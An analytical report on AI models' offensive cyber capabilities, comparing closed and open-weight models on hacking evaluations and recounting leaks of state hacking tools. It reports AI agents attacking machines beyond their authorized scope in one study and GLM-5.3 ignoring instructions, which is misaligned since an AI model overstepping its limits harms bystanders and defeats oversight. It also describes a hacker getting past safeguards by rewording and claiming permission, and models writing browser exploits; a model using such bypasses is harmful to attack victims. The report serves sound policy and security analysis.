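OpenAI and Irregular differ on how well Astra does against the best-protected systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold. A model crosses it if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the goal. OpenAI's evidence included an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and one that gave an ordinary user full administrator rights on an operating system. Irregular,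 however, found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

Both findings may be right, because the experts who led the OpenAI assessments may have chosen promising targets or spent more effort on each one. If so, the results are closer to what a state's hackers could achieve with the model than to what the model can do alone. The browser attack also needed the victim's browser to open a file, so it doesn't meet Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit.

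### Zero Energy

In the newest result, from 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no attack path built in deliberately.

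GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that its median run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, while the median for the older GPT-6 Astra was almost three times as long and cost $429. The fastest run took five hours, the figure in the headline. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent building the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a network and breaking into one are different tasks. AISI was more struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

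AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no passwords but started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The twelve-out-of-twelve result therefore shows how well they can move through a network and take it over, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users or cloud systems, so an attacker has fewer openings but also less ground to cover. AISI has not yet run other companies' models on it, so nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 would do as well.

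### What people gain from using a model

A model's score when it works alone is a poor measure of how much it adds to a person's hacking ability. A hacker who could have written an exploit in a week only saves time by using a model that writes it in an hour, while a beginner may not know what to ask for. To measure the gain, researchers have to compare similar people with and without the model, and very few have done so.

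Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful experiment so far, reported in *Beyond Automation*. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use an AI agent and the other could use no AI. Everyone attacked a copy of the same network for eight hours. Two experts rated each weakness the participants found, from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a machine.

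The people with AI scored 66 points on average, and the people without it scored 27. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, but 13 of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses on the internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without.

Yu and colleagues also let the same AI agent attack the network by itself. It scored 76 points, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. People working with the agent got inside far more often than people or the agent did alone, so neither the agent's score nor its failure to get inside shows how much it can help a human attacker.

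The experiment is a limited guide to what states would gain. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused such work, and stronger models might help more. But the comparison group had no AI, so the experiment measures the gain from having AI rather than from replacing an older model with a better one. The average also combines people with different amounts of experience. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, which may hint that the best hackers gain less, but that is only one person.

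The researchers told participants which machines they could attack. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI, or their agents, went beyond those limits, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8, though four people accounted for most of the 505. A military unit using a similar agent might attack systems by accident.

Other studies are less useful for estimating how much AI helps hackers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which followed people using AI in a live hacking contest, found that experts wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices' weak prompts led to errors and failures. This suggests that a state needs some skilled people before a model is much use to it, although better models may need less careful instructions. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (March 2026) still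 described the size of the benefit as unclear. No published trial seems to have tested professional hackers using a model as strong as Mythos Preview, which is the case that matters most for states with large cyber forces.

### Why the scores can mislead

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The scores therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the model. They are the right measure for holders, who can remove the safeguards.

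The scores may also be too low, because testers spend limited effort on drawing out a model's full ability. Lee and Brumley stopped each attempt after 300 rounds of thinking and action. AISI found that models kept improving on its ranges up to the largest budget it allowed, and it expected further gains beyond that. AISI considers the Zero Energy results a lower bound, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or better instructions. An intelligence agency seeking one particular exploit could make many more attempts than a tester.

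Tests without defenders can overstate how well models would do against real companies, which have alarms and staff who respond to them. An intruder who sets off too many alarms loses access. On The Last Ones, models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, and on Zero Energy no security team was responding. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. On Irregular's small set of tasks on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was far better at almost everything else. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that models may be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in.

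During security evaluations over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). So the models' skills do work on real networks, at least on carelessly protected ones. Yet by late September nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of fixes that software makers were releasing. Safeguards and restricted access may have held attacks down, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the models, and some attacks take months to come to light. OpenAI had also announced GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier, so the lack of an observed rise doesn't show what effect the strongest models have.

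## How soon the same ability is free to download

In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5. Five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If downloadable models keep matching closed ones this quickly, governments can get the same ability by waiting, and a national AI programme adds much less to the danger.

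### What publishing the weights changes

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can withdraw them, because copies are on machines that the developer cannot see or reach, and anyone with a copy can make more. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off two models for every customer.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a developer that releases a model's weights also loses the chance to improve a safeguard after someone bypasses it. Anthropic's filter against the Amazon technique applied to every Fable 5 user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can add such a filter only to its own service, and people who have the weights can run the model elsewhere.

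How much the world loses this way depends on how well the safeguards on closed models worked. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each obstacle by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren argues that nobody can tell a hired tester from a criminal without knowing what the user intends.

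Developers of closed models can still notice a pattern of misuse over time, as Anthropic did with the Chinese group it caught in September 2025. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries more about open models, because attackers could privately run teams of hacking agents and check on them only occasionally.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, adapt it to its own work, pay only for the computing, and count on the model staying the same. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of UK AISI's own. Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

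### Measuring the lag

UK AISI measures the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests. For each open model, it looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026 it did this for DeepSeek V4-Pro and for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Someone with a technical background and little security knowledge could do 18 of the tasks, while eight required at least ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

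Both open models did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new. The institute gives these results less weight because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble sticking to a long plan.

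UK AISI concluded that open models lagged by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The apparent narrowing is based on only two models in 2026, and V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. But CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months.

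Epoch AI instead used its index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Which closed models those were depends on the date the count starts from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote in late October that the best open model matched the top closed models of six to seven months before, around the time of Mythos Preview. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August would go back to January or February, before the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

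Measurements disagree on whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, as one might expect given how many hacking requests closed developers block. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, shorter than its later figure for hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, whose general ability resembled that of a six-month-old model while its hacking resembled that of a four-month-old one. I would not read much into either difference.

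The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices, so a state running the open models on its own machines would pay a different amount.

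An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success is partly luck, but not if they all stall at the same step. On a real network, the failures might also alert the defenders.

### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, which Moonshot also released in July, seemed to suggest that they could not do so soon.

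K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview had done so on 18 of them three months earlier.

The gap was smaller on The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once it was inside. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

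So K3 was roughly on schedule at moving through networks but well behind at writing exploits. The exploit gap shrank within a month, though it might have lasted if distillation from Claude were the whole explanation, as The Decoder suggested.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model for this by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Such practice doesn't require a stronger model's answers, so an American company can't prevent it by filtering its own model's outputs. Z.ai may also have distilled American models, as the US agencies allege.

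Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, from ChinaTechNews (2026)). Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 without hints, or about 60%. If the scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploitation after four months. As with GPT-6 Astra, though, the flaws could have been in GLM-5.3's training data. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5, but that test no longer separates the best models.

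In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote this judgement in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which they wrote for Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers come to distrust open models. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. Admitting this goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, so the claim deserves some weight.

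Their criticism of the safeguards deserves less weight. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Amazon's researchers had got past Claude's safeguards in June with a different technique. The comparison also matters little to a state that runs the downloaded model itself.

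Irregular's results were more modest. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which a military unit might consider a serious defect in a model meant to attack one network and leave others alone.

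GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3 because it has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many. At one byte per weight, it should fit on a single server with eight specialised chips. The chips would cost roughly $240,000 to $400,000 at the prices used earlier for Kimi K3, which almost any government and many criminal groups could afford. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

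### Six versions of Firefox

Benchmarks use old flaws, so Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on current software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which examined the patch gap in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The gap exists because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's public code before the update containing them reaches users.

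The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They built a realistic offline environment and tested GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, giving it only the information that was public on the day each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to make a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except loading the page.

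In one attempt, the model spotted an upcoming fix for a memory flaw and worked out how to use the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The model then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work, and added stages until the page worked. It succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interfered, though the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

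The $1,000 figure excludes most of the effort. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build the environment. A real hacker would need some of that preparation and the skill to do it. For a state, $100,000 is trivial, and it would pay for the preparation only once.

The six successes are also weaker evidence about future attacks than they seem. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw (a zero-day) to get past the browser's normal protections. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder until someone finds a replacement. But because the model had the zero-day as well as the published fixes, publishing fixes more carefully would not have removed the whole problem.

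GLM-5.3 failed in its attacks on Chrome. The researchers spent around $100,000 on computing for the attempt, compared with about $6,000 for the six successful Firefox attacks once the environment was ready. The failure is consistent with the model's good score on ExploitBench, because that benchmark leaves out Chrome's outer compartment. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

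The Firefox attack would not have worked as a worm, because the victim has to load a page and the attacker doesn't get administrator rights. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the hacker must still get people to visit the page, so the exploit is one step of several. The attack would still suit a spy quite well, since it lets the attacker read files, including saved passwords, and stolen passwords can give access to a company's network.

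### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more follow-up training, in which it practised tasks from hundreds of fields. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

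UK AISI published its results on 8 December. On a new range, Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance, so the two models appear about equal. Neither model finished Zero Energy, the hardest range.

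Doing Life resembles a real company more closely than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods turned off and signed network traffic. A successful run cost about $42. UK AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, while K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it and did not refuse any requests.

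Moonshot's trimming therefore didn't stop the model from attacking networks. Success on the ranges may depend more on finding passwords and moving between machines than on writing difficult exploits. Someone with the weights might also restore some of the lost skill by further training, although relearning a skill is probably harder than unlearning a refusal. The trimming may still matter for attacks limited mainly by the quality of the exploit, such as a worm.

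UK AISI considers that the lag has "broadly held" since July. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro in late October, a gap of four to five months. This is better evidence of a short lag than the July figures, because K3.1 Pro had to match a model released after the April jump.

### Do the newest closed models keep a decisive lead?

By the time K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, the closed models had improved further. GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy and had helped experts attack a well-protected browser, the kind of target on which GLM-5.3 failed.

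People who believe in a lasting lead are right that the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If the length of hacking task that models can do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can do tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the leader can. When the leader can do a 20-hour task, the open model can do one of seven to eleven hours, and the difference in hours also doubles every 4.7 months.

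A four-month lead may decide whether an attack works against a fully updated Chrome or a company with an alert security team. It matters much less against a network that K3.1 Pro can already take over, and many organisations probably have weaker security than Doing Life. An attacker only needs a model good enough to breach the victim, so better models elsewhere don't protect the victim unless defenders use them to fix the flaws first.

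Computing power gives the leading countries a more durable advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. A small state can run a copy of GLM-5.3 on one server, but it can't run ten thousand copies to search all the world's important software. Even so, the Firefox experiment shows how much an attacker could do with one target and $1,000.

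### What is left for national programmes

GLM-5.3 came close to the level of Mythos Preview in August, and Lambert thinks it passed that level. K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5, at least on networks. So by November 2026 any government that could afford the hardware and find people to operate it could have this ability, without a laboratory, a cluster or a national AI strategy.

Most national models would be worse than what these governments can download. For example, there is no sign that South Korea's A.X K1 approaches China's K3.1 Pro at hacking. If a country of similar means cancelled its programme, its cyber command could use K3.1 Pro instead and might be better off. Analysts estimating how much danger a national programme adds should compare it with that alternative, and the difference will often be close to zero.

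A state's own programme can still be useful in some cases. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which raised it to the level of Mythos 5 in about three months. A state with enough computing could likewise try to push a free model beyond what others can download, though Moonshot has not shown what a narrower effort aimed only at hacking would cost. China and the United States can train leading models themselves, and their programmes clearly do add something. A government may also have reasons to avoid a Chinese model, such as fear of hidden flaws in the code it writes.

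Uren draws a stronger conclusion, that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on protecting systems. I think this goes slightly too far, because a delay of four to seven months is worth having if somebody uses it. But restrictions on closed models can only delay access while others keep publishing open ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk don't cover open models so far.

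How dangerous it is for everyone to have the ability is a separate question. Lambert argued in early October that even if Mythos had been open-weight in April, the result would have been "an acceleration" rather than a step change in risk. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert still largely held this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

The argument also depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped, by choice or on Beijing's orders, the lag would grow and national programmes would start to matter again. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's trimming suggest that both companies already see some danger in publishing. However, they can't recall GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, so a later change of policy would limit only how much better the free models become.

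## How secret state tools have reached others

Z.ai and Moonshot chose to publish their models, whereas states keep their best hacking tools secret. Even so, several of those tools have reached rival spies and criminals since 2010. Researchers analyzed one after it spread further than intended, rivals copied others from networks where the tools were in use, the Shadow Brokers published a collection, and an insider sold some for cryptocurrency. A national cyber-capable model could reach others in some of these ways but not all.

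Most of the well-documented cases involve tools that were American or probably American. The United States has a large arsenal, and its courts and technology companies publish a good deal about the tools it loses. Other governments may have lost as many without the public learning of it, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often such tools leak.

### Stuxnet

An attacker usually has to deliver a copy of the tool to the victim. Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers, most of them far from the Iranian centrifuges it was meant to damage. A small security company in Belarus found it in June 2010 on a customer's machines in Iran. Within months, researchers in several countries had analyzed it and published how it worked.

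Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days, including one in the code that draws the icons of shortcut files. Opening a folder that contained a malicious shortcut, for example on a USB stick, was enough to run the attacker's program. Microsoft released a fix in August 2010, but working exploits were already public, and criminals were still using them against unpatched computers more than five years later.

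Stuxnet's payload, the part that damaged the centrifuges, was not reused in this way. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who led one of the main analyses, showed that it attacked only a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motors, which matched the Iranian plant. The political scientist Jon Lindsay also describes the payload as specific to its target, and concludes that attacks of this kind favour strong states because they require so much intelligence about a single target. Langner warned, however, that a later attacker would have to rewrite the payload but could still copy the method of deceiving the controllers.

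On this evidence, the reusable part of a leaked weapon is the exploit for common software, which works wherever people run that software. Someone could now ask a cyber-capable model to adapt Stuxnet's payload to a power station, but the model would still need detailed plans of the station, which the worm's code doesn't contain.

### Copying a tool from the victim's side

Rivals can also copy a tool quietly, without waiting for researchers to publish anything. If someone were recording the traffic when a foreign agency broke into the freight company's server with the over-long message described earlier, the recording would contain the whole message. A skilled person could work out from it which flaw the agency had used.

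Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes two attacks by a hacking group of that name, which other researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool that installed a back door called DoublePulsar. An hour later, it used the same tool against an educational institution in Belgium. DoublePulsar came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers whom most researchers take to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). It only became public when the Shadow Brokers published it more than a year after the two attacks.

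Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar, unlike the leaked one, contained code for newer versions of Windows. The group also never used the control software that accompanied the leaked tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Of three explanations for how Buckeye got the tools, Symantec found most support for the group having rebuilt them from recorded traffic, and less for a break-in at a poorly secured Equation Group server or a rogue insider.

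*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), a study for the security company Check Point, found more signs that Buckeye worked from a recording of network traffic. Buckeye's programmers built the network messages by hand and filled some fields with fixed numbers that would normally change with every connection. They left in scraps of messages that the tool never uses, along with what looks like the name of a computer and its user. They also had to find their own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group already had an exploit that did this, so a group with the original files would hardly have needed to find another.

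Lechtik and Grossman conclude that Buckeye got its exploit for "a fraction of the resources" that the original had required. But the people who built it were already highly skilled, and Lechtik and Grossman judge that they knew the relevant part of Windows about as well as the NSA did. A weaker state with the same recording of a successful attack might have failed to build the exploit. Cyber-capable models could change this, because GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from published fixes, and such a recording would probably be at least as useful.

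Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using its exploit tool until at least September 2018, and compiled a new version in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft had fixed the group's own zero-day. Buckeye may have carried on unnoticed, or it may have passed the tool to an associated group. In the second case, an exploit that began with the NSA would have changed hands twice without anyone publishing it.

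Copying an exploit's files takes less skill than rebuilding it from traffic. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), also for Check Point, describes a case of such copying. Jian is an exploit that another group linked to China, APT31, used from 2015 at the latest. It gives administrator rights to an intruder who is already inside a computer. Itkin and Cohen found that it was a clone of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 or earlier. The core of the copy is dated 27 October 2014, about two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published the original.

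APT31's programmers don't seem to have fully understood the code they copied. Jian includes code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group's version, EpMe, included that code only because it shared a module with another exploit. A debugging message in Jian mentions an "overflow", which is not the kind of flaw Jian exploits. The programmers also began renumbering the Windows versions but stopped halfway, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

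Jian worked despite all this. The flaw stayed a zero-day until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed it after the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin caught and reported the exploit, which was probably used against an American target.

Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 took the files during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, during one on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or in an attack on the NSA's own infrastructure. In the first two scenarios, APT31 could copy the exploit because the NSA had used it. An agency that doesn't know its exploit has been copied has no new reason to get the flaw fixed, so its own country may stay exposed to the copy.

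### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

The Shadow Brokers took a large part of the NSA's collection and gave it to everyone. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The best-known was EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. These are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers appear and offer Equation Group tools at auction |
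| 8 January 2017 | They publish a list of files showing that they have EternalBlue and related exploits |
| 14 February 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly round of security fixes |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaws that EternalBlue and three related exploits use |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploits |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft releases emergency fixes for old versions of Windows that it no longer supports |
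| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread |

EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when it became public. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), published on the day of the leak, listed nine leaked exploits that Microsoft's updates already blocked and said that the other three did not work on any version of Windows the company still supported. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the March fix, had warned that the worst of the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server by sending it specially crafted messages.

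The timing of Microsoft's patch was probably not luck. The NSA had reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years and warned Microsoft only when it learned that the exploit might have been stolen. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw but named nobody for this one. A Microsoft spokesperson said there could be several reasons, such as the report coming from an employee or from someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

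The fix protected only the people who installed it. Within two weeks of the leak, attackers had used the published tools to infect more than 200,000 computers. Criminals added EternalBlue to other malicious software over the following months, and millions of computers were still vulnerable in late 2018.

Halstead and Righetti call the leak an unusual natural experiment. Attackers launched two very large worms within weeks of getting NSA exploits, which suggests that a lack of good exploits had been limiting them. The group Buckeye, by contrast, had its own exploit for one of the leaked flaws from March 2016. The exploit could give it full control of a machine over a network, but Buckeye seems to have used it only to steal information. Two other states released destructive worms within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA's version.

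A leak to a single spy service looks much less dangerous than a public leak. A spy service has reasons to keep a good exploit secret, whereas a public leak reaches whichever government or gang is most willing to do damage. But the evidence here is a single comparison, and Buckeye's exploit may have been less suitable for a worm than EternalBlue.

### The executive and the broker

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit developer owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge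 sentenced him on 24 February 2026.

Williams signed several contracts with the broker for an initial payment and then regular payments for technical support. Prosecutors put the total price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost the company $35 million.

Buyers pay for support because exploits need upkeep. A new version of Windows or Chrome can break an exploit even if nobody has fixed the flaw, and then somebody who understands the code has to adapt the exploit. This has made buyers depend on their suppliers. Someone with a cyber-capable model might be able to do more of the upkeep alone, so a stolen exploit would stay useful for longer.

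MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker, Operation Zero, sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". A US attorney said that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the department's announcement doesn't describe any attack that used them. The harm may be secret, or may consist of spying that the victims haven't noticed.

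Tighter network security might not have stopped Williams, who ran the business and could presumably reach its most valuable files as part of the job.

### Coruna

A kit of iPhone exploits called Coruna passed between at least three parties in 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Its 23 exploits form five complete chains for taking over a phone, which together cover versions of Apple's software released from September 2019 to December 2023. The victim only has to open a web page.

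Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them against chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code in many Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites. These sites attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

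The number of potential victims grew as the kit passed to less careful users. The criminals once deployed a debugging version that exposed all the internal code names, so Google learned that the kit was probably called Coruna. Google could not tell how the kit had changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

The kit's origin is also uncertain. Its internal notes are in fluent English. The mobile security company iVerify thinks the US government or one of its contractors very likely built it. In Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), iVerify cofounder Rocky Cole calls this "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet".

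Kaspersky (2026) concluded from the code that Coruna is an updated version of the software behind Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that attacked the phones of dozens of Kaspersky employees. Russian officials have blamed the NSA for that campaign. Kaspersky is a Russian company and was a victim, but its finding is that the two pieces of software share authors, and its announcement does not name a government.

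In January 2024, almost two years before the criminals got Coruna, Apple fixed the browser flaw that Coruna's newest exploit chain used. The criminals could still use the exploit because many people don't update their phones, so an exploit evidently doesn't have to be new to work for mass theft.

No known attack using the copied or sold tools in these cases has come near the billion-dollar threshold. The attackers wanted secrets or money, and they could get neither from a phone that had stopped working. Of these cases, only the Shadow Brokers' public release led to damage on that scale.

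### How weights differ from exploits

An agency that attacks with the help of a model sends the victim only what the model has written. The weights stay on the agency's machines, so a rival watching the victim's network can't copy them as Buckeye and APT31 copied exploits. This would change if attackers began to put models inside their malware. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), Oliver Stephenson raises the possibility of malware that carries a sophisticated AI agent. But GLM-5.3 is about 320 gigabytes at one byte per weight, far too large for a worm to copy from machine to machine without slowing down and attracting attention.

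A model's weights can still be stolen, sold or published. Whoever obtained them could then use the model to keep finding new flaws as software makers fixed the old ones, and to adapt old exploits to new versions of the software.

An owner who discovers that its model has been stolen has no good remedy. The NSA could report a few flaws to Microsoft, which then blocked four exploits with one update, but no update can block a model. The owner could use its own copy to look for flaws the thief was likely to find, and report them. But those flaws would be spread across many companies' products, and each company would have to write a fix and persuade its customers to install it.

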